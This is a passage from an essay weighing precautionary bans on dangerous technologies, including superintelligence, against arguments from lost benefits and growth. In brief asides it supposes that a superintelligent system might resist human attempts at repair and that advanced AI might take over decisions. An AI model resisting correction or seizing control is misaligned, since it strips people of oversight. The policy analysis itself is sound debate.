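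Stewart proposes a two-step rule for cases in which experts disagree. The regulator first discards every option that is not the best under at least one credible estimate, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value under its least favourable estimate. Suppose experts who fear natural pandemics score release at 100, laboratory research at 80 and a ban at 30, while experts who fear the vaccine score them at 0, 45 and 50. The first step discards laboratory research, which neither group ranks highest, and the second chooses the ban, even though research never scores below 45 and the ban scores as low as 30. If the regulator also treats estimates midway between the two groups as credible, research is best under some of them, so it survives the first step and wins the second. The rule's advice therefore depends heavily on which estimates the regulator accepts as credible.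 Stewart gives slowing AI research as an example of a decision under such uncertainty, since it might help to prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

Paul Bartha and his co-authors, whose work Stewart discusses, reverse the order of the steps, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected benefit. One way to apply this to the vaccine is to add up the chance of a pandemic from any source under each policy and choose the policy with the lowest total. This seems the most faithful of the repairs to the idea of precaution, and it does not contradict itself, because it counts both dangers in the same total. But it requires at least a rough judgement of which policy has the lower total, and even the smallest reduction in the chance of a pandemic would outweigh any ordinary benefit.

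A regulator who can make such a judgement may not need deep uncertainty to justify caution. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that the better basis for precaution is risk aversion, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

### Far-fetched disasters

All of these rules need some way to exclude far-fetched possibilities. If a bare possibility were enough, every decision would again lead to Sunstein's paralysis, because anyone can imagine a disaster resulting from either choice. Stewart cites the worry that a child saved from drowning in the Danube might grow up to commit mass atrocities. Someone could just as easily imagine that the edited rice will feed a child who grows up to prevent a war.

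One remedy is to ignore any danger whose probability falls below a set level, as Peterson's precaution condition does by leaving out negligible chances. But precaution is supposed to help when nobody knows the probability. Small chances can also add up, as with the pesticides, so a government that ignores each of them may run a considerable risk.

The other remedy is to require a mechanism. One version of the principle that Steel considers, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. This condition does not require a probability. Crossbreeding between rice and its wild relatives would meet it, and so would a mirror bacterium that the immune system fails to recognise. A claim that the rice will start a war would not meet it unless the person making the claim could supply the steps in between.

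Spelling out the steps to a disaster is not enough, though, if each step is doubtful. Koplin and colleagues discuss the suggestion that deep cuts in carbon emissions might cause economic hardship, which might destabilise governments, which might lead to nuclear war. Each step is conceivable, but the whole chain is much less likely than any one step, and they allow that it may not be plausible enough to count. A government has to apply the same standard of plausibility to disasters that might follow from banning a technology as to disasters the technology itself might cause.

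A test of this kind will also miss some real dangers. CFCs would have passed it until someone considered their effect on the ozone layer. No standard of evidence can screen out fantasies and still catch a harm nobody has imagined. Monitoring after release can help with such harms if the damage appears slowly and people can reverse it, but not if the first sign is a catastrophe.

When the evidence for a mechanism is mixed, officials must also decide whether to risk a false alarm or a missed danger. Peterson, who rejects precaution as a rule for action, accepts it here as a rule for belief. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time. Peterson argues that if the researchers had started from the belief that the drug might be dangerous, they would have had reason not to dose all six together. He thinks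 risk assessors should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but he does not accept that everyone must believe a product is hazardous until someone proves it safe. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (2025) addresses the related question of how lawmaking institutions should form their beliefs.

Peterson argues for preferring false alarms because wrongly believing a substance dangerous is "seldom disastrous". That is true of most new drugs and pesticides, since people can usually manage without another. It would not be true of the spreading vaccine if a false alarm stopped work on it and a natural pandemic followed.

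## The case for a worldwide ban

The spreading vaccine was a hard case because either choice might lead to a pandemic. Supporters of a ban usually think their case is easier, because the technology could destroy everything and a ban would deprive people only of benefits they can live without. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known argument of this kind in 2000.

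### Joy's argument

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. He wrote a personal essay rather than a proof, but his reasoning breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but one engineered microbe or microscopic machine can become many.
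2. Using them destructively takes knowledge more than rare materials. People have to mine and refine uranium, whereas they can copy an idea freely.
3. Mass destruction therefore comes within reach of individuals and small groups, a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later analysed in his "vulnerable world hypothesis". Joy had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and who might have killed far more as a molecular biologist.
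4. No defence will be ready in time, or the defence will be as dangerous as the threat. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the planet. Joy answered that it might turn on living things, as immune systems sometimes attack the body.
5. The only realistic course is therefore to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the research that leads to them.

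The fourth premise matters most, because good defences would make the first three much less frightening. Joy's evidence for it was thin. Apart from Drexler's shield, he relied mainly on America's 1980s plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had called nonsense. Neither example is much evidence about disease, against which vaccines and quarantine often work. The premise is more convincing for a mirror bacterium, since immune systems might not recognise it.

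Joy took his model of relinquishment from the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, officials realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily. On this reasoning, even a responsible country makes itself less safe by doing the research first. He accepted that a ban on commercial technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

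### The arithmetic of ruin

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 per cent, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Nobody can check such figures, and a sceptic can offer lower ones. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, tried to make a case for severe limits that doesn't depend on any estimate.

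They object to expected-value reasoning, in which a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. This works well when people can recover from a loss, but badly when they cannot. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything she owns on a bet with a 60 per cent chance of tripling her money and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.8, so by this reasoning she should keep playing. After ten rounds her expected wealth is about 357 times what she started with, but the chance that she has any money left is 0.6 per cent. The average is high only because the rare gambler who wins every round ends up with 59,049 times her original stake. An investor who backed thousands of separate gamblers could rely on that average, but humanity cannot, because it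 is in the position of a single gambler.

A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if it is repeated for long enough. If a technology carries a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The risk in any one year looks small, and anyone who accepted it last year has the same reason to accept it this year. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

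This overstates the danger of a risk that people take only once, since a single 0.1 per cent risk stays at 0.1 per cent. Taleb and colleagues would answer that people who survive one such risk usually take another. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it falls fast enough, ruin may never become likely.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument is weaker. They measure a harm by the amount of destruction multiplied by its duration. Extinction lasts for ever, so they count its harm as infinite, and even the smallest chance of an infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit. But then a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has the same infinite expected harm as a one-in-two chance, and the method cannot rank them. On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was broadly sympathetic to the paper, but one of his readers wondered whether the benefits of modified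 crops might be infinite too, "or at least very very large". Another pointed out that if each person's lifetime holds a finite amount of good, so does the future of humanity, and extinction would forfeit only a finite amount.

A strong case for caution doesn't have to assume an infinite loss, however. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Joy mentions that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world by setting fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, said he later ruled it out entirely. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Few governments would knowingly approve a peacetime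 experiment with that expected death toll.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of economic growth under advanced AI. In the model, a planner weighs faster growth against a higher risk of extinction. How much risk the planner accepts depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is above one, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows. In standard models of this type, the value of consumption then approaches a ceiling, so even limitless wealth brings a limited gain, while extinction takes away everything. If risk aversion is one or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and more still if growth is faster. So a reasonable person could reject the near-zero tolerance of Taleb and colleagues, but only by placing a very high value on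 extra consumption for people who are already rich.

### A duty to people not yet born

Under the ruin argument, the loss of the future is a harm, which raises the question of what living people owe to those who don't yet exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that older ethics had no answer. Its rules covered only neighbours and contemporaries, because people's actions had little effect on anyone else. Modern technology can damage the whole biosphere, and the damage can be cumulative and irreversible.

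Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could consistently will everyone to follow. Jonas noticed that humanity could meet this standard and still end itself, because the idea that the human race will one day stop involves no contradiction. He proposed a new command, that the effects of an action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, and thought governments would be tempted to disobey because technical power grows faster than the ability to foresee its results, and because the people who will suffer those results have no vote and no lobby. He considered ignorance of the ultimate consequences a reason for restraint in itself.

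In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas turned this into a rule that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that in practice this means giving the bad forecast priority over the good one when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high. Dinneen credits Jonas's book with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although West German law had begun to use the principle before the book appeared.

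One objection to a duty to the unborn is that people who do not exist cannot have rights. *technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, recounts Jonas's reply that the model for all responsibility is a parent's care for a child, which asks for nothing in return. The comparison is imperfect because the child already exists. Jonas admitted in 1972 that he could not prove the duty and that this was where he got "stuck". A supporter of a ban usually does not need this proof, since a pandemic that ended humanity would also kill everyone now alive. That would be a grave loss even without counting the unborn, though counting them makes it much larger.

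The word "genuine" in Jonas's command could justify much wider bans. He was troubled by the genetic redesign of humans, by drugs and electrodes that control behaviour, and by greatly extended lifespans, none of which necessarily threatens anyone's survival. People disagree far more about what makes a human life genuine than about whether extinction would be bad, so a ban on these grounds would be much harder to justify to the whole world.

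### Why everywhere, and why early

A national ban gives little protection against a harm that crosses borders. One reader of Gelman's post suggested banning genetically modified crops in America and allowing them elsewhere. Another replied that if the crops could really ruin the planet's ecosystem, it would hardly matter which continent grew them first.

Suppose ten countries each have a laboratory with an independent 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing ruin. Over a century, the combined chance is 63 per cent. If nine of the countries close their laboratories, it falls to 9.5 per cent. A partial ban would therefore be well worth having, but the tenth country's laboratory could still ruin the other nine. The tenth country might also take in their scientists and investors, and run greater risks than before. Only a ban in every country would satisfy people who accept no risk of ruin.

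Competition is another reason for a ban to include everyone. The British politician Lord Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined it. A company that stops alone loses business to its rivals and may not make anyone safer.

Joy based his case for acting early on the history of the atomic bomb. American physicists began the work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the most likely reason was the project's momentum. In June 1946 the United States submitted a plan for international control to the United Nations, which never adopted it. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy expected the newer technologies to be even harder to stop, because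 companies were developing them for profit and nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. He also thought the last step in developing them might be small and sudden, unlike the huge effort behind the first atomic test, so the world might get no clear warning.

The deadline for banning AI is more specific. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that governments could monitor a ban now because frontier AI depends on a few suppliers. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to print them. Miotti expects better chips and algorithms to reduce the resources needed to build such systems, perhaps within a few years, until monitoring becomes impossible and terrorists could build them too.

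Joy's second premise was that the technologies he feared need no rare materials, but Miotti thinks a ban on superintelligence is feasible precisely because AI still needs them. A technology that needed none would be especially dangerous and especially hard to ban. Supporters of a ban therefore have to act before such a technology exists, when the evidence of danger is still weak.

Forecasts of these dangers will sometimes be wrong. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular manufacturing "quite likely within the next 20 years", and it has not happened. A ban at that time would have given up research to prevent a danger that is still hypothetical. A supporter can reply that extinction is irreversible, so it is better to risk a needless ban, which governments can later lift. That is a good reply if the ban does little harm while it lasts and does not itself make ruin more likely.

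### Whether stopping is safe

The second condition is harder to meet. A halt to new technology would not remove existing nuclear weapons or laboratories full of dangerous germs. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the arithmetic of ruin in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue against stopping.

Their simplest model assigns each level of technology a hazard rate, the chance of a man-made catastrophe per unit of time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the hazards over all future time add up to a finite sum, so the hazard has to fall towards zero quickly enough. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, a catastrophe is certain eventually. If progress halves the hazard every century, the yearly risks add up to about 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, halving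 the hazard every 50 years, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the hazard might fall because some inventions, such as vaccines, reduce danger directly, and because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Neither effect is guaranteed, and they acknowledge that hoping for a reversal may seem naive if technology has made the world more dangerous so far. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

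This is a serious problem for a general ban on technology, but a much smaller one for a narrow ban. In the simple model, all technologies speed up or slow down together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. When they add a government to the model, the government's safety measures can include bans on risky production methods.

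The result also changes when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it afterwards. If each new experiment carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, faster progress brings the experiments closer together without changing their number, while a society that never runs an experiment avoids its risk. Building the first mirror bacterium looks more like this case. Forgoing it would not increase the world's exposure to the nuclear weapons it already has.

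Taleb and colleagues treat the danger of stopping mainly as a risk of famine without modified crops. They compare the argument that we need these crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and they point out other ways to feed people, such as burning less American maize as fuel. This is a fair reply about famine, because humanity could survive one and has other ways to prevent it. It would not work against a threat of extinction that only the forbidden technology could prevent.

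### Single dangers and whole fields

Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that can spread through a whole system, so they would not ban everything risky. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car does not cause other pedestrians to die, and they consider the risks of small-scale nuclear power local enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They also exempt vaccination. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because the plants can crossbreed with wild relatives and farmers grow a few varieties over enormous areas.

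But modified crops differ. A reader of Gelman's blog distinguished a tomato altered with its own genes from one that carries a fish gene. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues' project web page, *The Precautionary Principle*, now limits the term modified organisms to "transgenics", which carry genes transferred from elsewhere. This is an improvement, but the category still includes both crops with many wild relatives nearby and crops with none, although the first are far more likely to spread their genes.

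Telling such cases apart requires biology, which Taleb and colleagues treat as secondary. They say nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. Another of Gelman's readers replied that anyone who wants to know whether a particular wheel is fair should ask how it was built. The mathematics shows what follows if a crop carries a continuing risk of ruin, but finding out whether it does requires evidence about the crop.

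Most current supporters of bans have avoided this objection by choosing narrow targets. The scientists alarmed by mirror life want to stop the creation of one kind of organism but allow medicines made from mirror molecules. Miotti would prohibit superintelligence. Hunt wants a moratorium on it but would let beneficial uses of AI flourish without "sweeping regulations". The ETC Group's call for a halt to nanotechnology was an exception because it covered a whole field.

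Joy's position was less clear than his reputation suggests. He wrote of giving up "certain kinds of knowledge", called rice engineered to contain vitamin A "probably a good thing", and said his main concern about genetic engineering was that somebody might create a plague. The treaties he admired ban weapons but allow other work in biology and chemistry. But he never specified what should be banned and what should be allowed, and he also wanted people to seek alternatives to perpetual economic growth, which suggests much broader limits.

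His premises support the narrower reading. An enzyme in washing powder cannot copy itself, and most uses of genetic engineering give no one access to a weapon. The premises apply together only to particular things, such as a contagious germ that one person could make and no vaccine could stop.

Joy had two reasons to distrust narrow limits. He thought a series of small, sensible advances could add up to a great danger, so that no single step would seem worth banning. He also expected inspectors to struggle to tell forbidden work from similar permitted work, and a broader ban would leave less permitted work that could serve as a disguise. Both are good reasons to set the limit some way short of the danger, for example by forbidding the last few steps towards a mirror organism as well as the organism itself. They do not justify giving up a whole field, especially one that supplies defences.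 A ban on all genetic engineering would stop much of the work on new vaccines, and so help to make Joy's fourth premise true.

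## The case against a ban: lost benefits and stagnation

A ban on all genetic engineering would stop much of the work on vaccines, and opponents of bans think that stopping almost any technology would sacrifice similar benefits. People already die of diseases, hunger and accidents that better technology could prevent, so a halt would leave them exposed to these dangers. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

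### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes a definition of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A government that forbids the sale of a drug is practising anticipation. An inventive drug industry is a source of resilience because it can develop treatments for diseases that nobody predicted.

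He objected to anticipation mainly because it demands "trial without error". People find out what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule against trying anything until its results are certain would forbid everything. He also warned that if trials become more expensive, people will make fewer of them and existing hazards will go on doing harm, a warning quoted in *Permissionless Innovation*, a Mercatus Center book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. For example, farmers who cannot use the nitrogen-supplying bacterium will keep spreading artificial fertiliser, some of which already washes into rivers.

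A ban can also replace a familiar danger with an unfamiliar one. Wildavsky feared that bans on slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use would lead manufacturers to substitute chemicals about which much less was known, according to a profile by Contemporary Thinkers. He also argued that "wealthier is healthier", because richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. A rule that makes people poorer may therefore cause deaths even if it prevents the harm it targets. He concluded that a safety regulation must save more people than it kills, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

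Resilience depends on errors being small enough to survive. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes a free society as one in which many people make small ventures into the unknown and some of them "come to grief". The rest learn from what happened. A trial of a new drug on a few dozen volunteers fits this description, but the release of a contagious mirror bacterium doesn't, because the first error might kill the people who would have learned from it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy. His argument is therefore strong against a ban on a whole field, where most mistakes are local, but weak against a ban on the few experiments that could end in ruin.

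Resilience still matters for those few dangers, because nobody can be sure that a ban will hold. If it failed, a society that had kept improving its vaccines, hospitals and food stores would have a better chance of coping.

### Putting the burden of proof on the regulator

The philosopher Max More, who had answered Joy in 2000, later offered a complete alternative to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting held by his organisation, the Extropy Institute. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under the principle, decision-makers must count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the harms it prevents, and must judge natural and man-made risks by the same standard. They may consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and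 significantly probable. If the activity also has benefits, they must discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. They must also set a date to review the decision.

More's principle would make a regulator assessing the rice with extra iron and zinc consider the effects on malnourished children as well as on wetlands, which answers Sunstein's complaint about one-sided caution. Much of the rest of the principle resembles the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which also called for proportionate measures, attention to the drawbacks of acting, and review. The main difference is from the Wingspread statement, which would keep a product off the market when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas More's principle would allow it to be sold.

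More's rule and the strong precautionary principle share a weakness. With a new technology, whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose because nobody has the evidence yet. A regulator who wanted to stop mirror bacteria could show that the harm would be severe but not that it was significantly probable. The proactionary principle also gives known threats precedence over hypothetical ones and immediate threats precedence over distant ones. It gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, but only after a restriction has passed the test of probability.

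In his earlier reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More argued that relinquishment would be unethical and unworkable. He thought that a successful worldwide agreement had practically zero chance, and that a partial one would disarm responsible people and leave powerful tools with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

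Whether this is right depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is an accident, every laboratory that closes lowers the total risk, even if others stay open. If it is a deliberate attack, closing the careful laboratories may prevent the development of a vaccine against it. Joy wanted everyone to stop, so More's point doesn't refute his proposal, but it is a serious objection to the incomplete ban that governments would be more likely to achieve.

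More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal punishment. Joy's version works only if relinquishment also requires little sacrifice. More thought the sacrifice was enormous, since billions of people suffer from diseases that genetic engineering and nanotechnology might cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of human beings, which people overlook because individuals die one at a time.

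This is a fair correction to anyone who assumes a halt would do no harm. But the extinction Joy feared differs in an important way from the deaths More describes, because it would leave no one to go on looking for cures. More also wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. People may decide that for themselves, but it is much harder to justify gambling with the lives of others who do not share the preference. More dismissed the danger from genetic engineering as insignificant compared with those from nanotechnology and AI, a judgement that looks less sound now that biologists have warned about mirror life.

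### Permissionless innovation

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, reduces the dispute to whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He argues that governments should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

Thierer's main example is the early internet, whose users were not allowed to trade on it until 1989. A 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook for students warned that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the network from which the internet grew, was "both anti-social and illegal". Once the government lifted the restrictions, online shops, search engines and social networks followed, and none of their founders had to apply for permission. Thierer points out that while the ban lasted, nobody could see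 what people were missing. People who would have benefited from a product that nobody built do not know who they are, so they cannot come forward as the victims of a dangerous product can. Critics of biotechnology rules make the same complaint about the children who went without Golden Rice, a variety engineered to contain vitamin A.

The example shows that a restriction can block large benefits without anyone noticing, but it is weak evidence about dangerous technologies. The ARPAnet rule governed how people used a government network and had nothing to do with safety. An online shop that fails can close. Thierer also chose the case knowing how well it turned out. He allows an exception himself in the revised Mercatus Center edition of his book, which reserves preemptive limits for "immediate and extreme threats to human welfare". Mirror bacteria would be an extreme threat, but not an immediate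 one if scientists are ten to 30 years from making them. By the time the threat was immediate, a ban might be too late.

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a precautionary approach to AI could likewise deprive people of life-saving benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a fuller case, in which government has a larger role.

### Resilience against misuse of AI

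In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A worldwide ban on frontier AI would take the same approach further.

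They argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If safety depends on keeping a capability out of the wrong hands, a leak or a cheaper way of training models can defeat the policy, and a society that has relied on it will have few other defences. Limits on who may build AI also leave more applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect all of them. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also shut out independent safety researchers, who need deep access to the most advanced systems.

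Narayanan and Kapoor would aim defences at the later stages of an attack, because a terrorist who gets advice from an AI model still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work equally well against a terrorist who had never used AI.

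Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. For years, automatic tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools to find and repair the flaws first, helped by better access to their own systems. During the transition, however, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies takes only one decision.

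Their argument is strongest against restrictions that would gain little time. They estimate that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so a government that restricts only the leading companies would have only those months to strengthen hospitals and power grids. The argument is weaker against a ban that would stop everyone from building more capable systems, because others would then have no newer model to catch up with.

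This argument also depends on AI remaining a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend most of their resilience measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, whatever AI turns out to be. But they acknowledge that others, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these because they think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent, but they want governments to be ready to change course if they are wrong. A supporter of a ban will answer that it may be impossible to change course by then, because a superintelligent system might resist attempts to repair the damage, unlike the computer worms that hospitals have recovered from.

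### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

An actual case makes it easier to judge the claim that safety measures can kill by making people poorer. After the meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, and within 14 months none was producing power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because the replacement electricity cost more.

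Power companies made up the shortage by burning more imported coal, gas and oil. Prices generally rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38 per cent around Tokyo, where nuclear plants had supplied 28 per cent of the electricity, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, where the nuclear share had been 3 per cent. Companies needed government permission to change household prices and had to justify any change by their costs. The increases were therefore not a result of households wanting more electricity, so the economists could treat the regional differences as a kind of natural experiment.

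Neidell and colleagues used monthly figures for Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. They compared households' spending on electricity before and after the price increases and found that people cut their consumption a month or two after prices rose, especially in winter, when most homes in Japan use electricity for heating. They also measured how many more people died in very cold weather and found that this effect grew stronger as electricity became more expensive. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

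They compared this with the accident's death toll. Nobody had yet directly attributed a death to radiation from the plant, though one projection put the eventual number at 130. A newspaper estimated, from interviews with local authorities, that the evacuation caused 1,232 deaths. These total 1,362, slightly more than the deaths in the 21 cities. The conclusion that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the estimate to the rest of the country. The cities held 28 per cent of the population, so the same death rate everywhere would mean about 4,600 deaths. This extrapolation is plausible, but small towns may differ from the cities in their residents' ages, how homes are heated and how much prices rose.

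The design gives good evidence that higher prices made cold weather deadlier, but it cannot show that Japan should have kept its reactors running. The shutdown could not undo the accident, so judging it requires comparing the deaths it caused with those that continued operation would have caused, including the risk of a second accident. World oil prices also peaked in 2012, so the shutdown may not explain the whole increase in prices, and the government might have prevented some of the deaths by helping people with their heating bills. On the other hand, the estimate stops at 2014, although the higher prices lasted longer, and it leaves out any deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

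Nearly all the deaths attributed to the accident in this comparison came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. In both the evacuation and the shutdown, officials acted against a danger that people feared, and the action harmed people in a less noticeable way. But the shutdown took away something people in Japan already depended on, while a ban on a technology that nobody uses yet doesn't leave anyone without heating. Over time, though, such a ban may cause more deaths than the shutdown did.

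### Growing through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that a society can't make itself safe by stagnating grew out of a paper Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

In Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to Cᵃ ÷ Hᵇ, where C is total consumption, H is the amount society spends on safety, *a* measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *b* measures how strongly safety spending lowers it. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3. If consumption and safety spending both double, the risk rises by about 7 per cent. If consumption doubles and safety spending quadruples, the risk falls by about 13 per cent. Aschenbrenner expects rich societies to make the second choice, because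 as people grow richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Risk then rises at first and later falls, and growth makes the fall come sooner.

An invented example shows why faster growth could help. Suppose a society faces a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of extinction until it is four times richer, when it can afford to remove the danger. With growth of 2 per cent a year, reaching that point takes 70 years, and the total risk is about 30 per cent. If growth slows to 1 per cent, it takes 139 years and the total risk is about 50 per cent. If growth speeds up to 4 per cent, it takes 35 years, and the total risk falls to about 22 per cent even if the faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.7 per cent. In this example, 4 per cent growth is safer than 2 per cent unless it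 at least doubles the yearly risk, to about 1 per cent.

The result depends on society spending its wealth on safety. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader endorses the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that Aschenbrenner treats safety policy as if the whole world made a single rational decision. Real countries compete, and each gets only part of the benefit from its own safety spending, so they may spend too little however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the mechanism assumes people are still in charge. If advanced AI takes over decisions before anyone realises that growth is adding to the danger, the shift towards safety may never happen.

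*Summary: High risk, low reward* sets out another objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad. Consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, but the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. A society could give up many comforts and be no safer from an engineered virus. Aschenbrenner himself found that if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

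Even if the model is right, faster growth may not be the best protection. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a response to his work, points out that a society could spend a larger share of its income on safety without changing its rate of growth. In its example, cutting the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent would reduce the total risk over 70 years from about 30 per cent to 16 per cent, a better result than doubling the growth rate.

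### How much risk growth is worth

Aschenbrenner asks whether growth makes extinction less likely. The economist Charles Jones considers the case in which it makes extinction more likely, and asks how much of that risk is worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes and then switch it off, keeping its gains if it has survived. The calculation goes as follows:

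1. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its present level, and the chance of having survived is e^(−0.01T).
2. Running the AI for one more year adds 10 per cent to consumption and brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, the expected loss is 1 per cent of *v*. The gain is larger as long as *v* is below 10.
3. In the United States today *v* is about 6, because economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.
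4. Jones first assumes "log utility", under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With today's consumption counted as 1, *v* is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means that people are consuming about 55 times as much as now.
5. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

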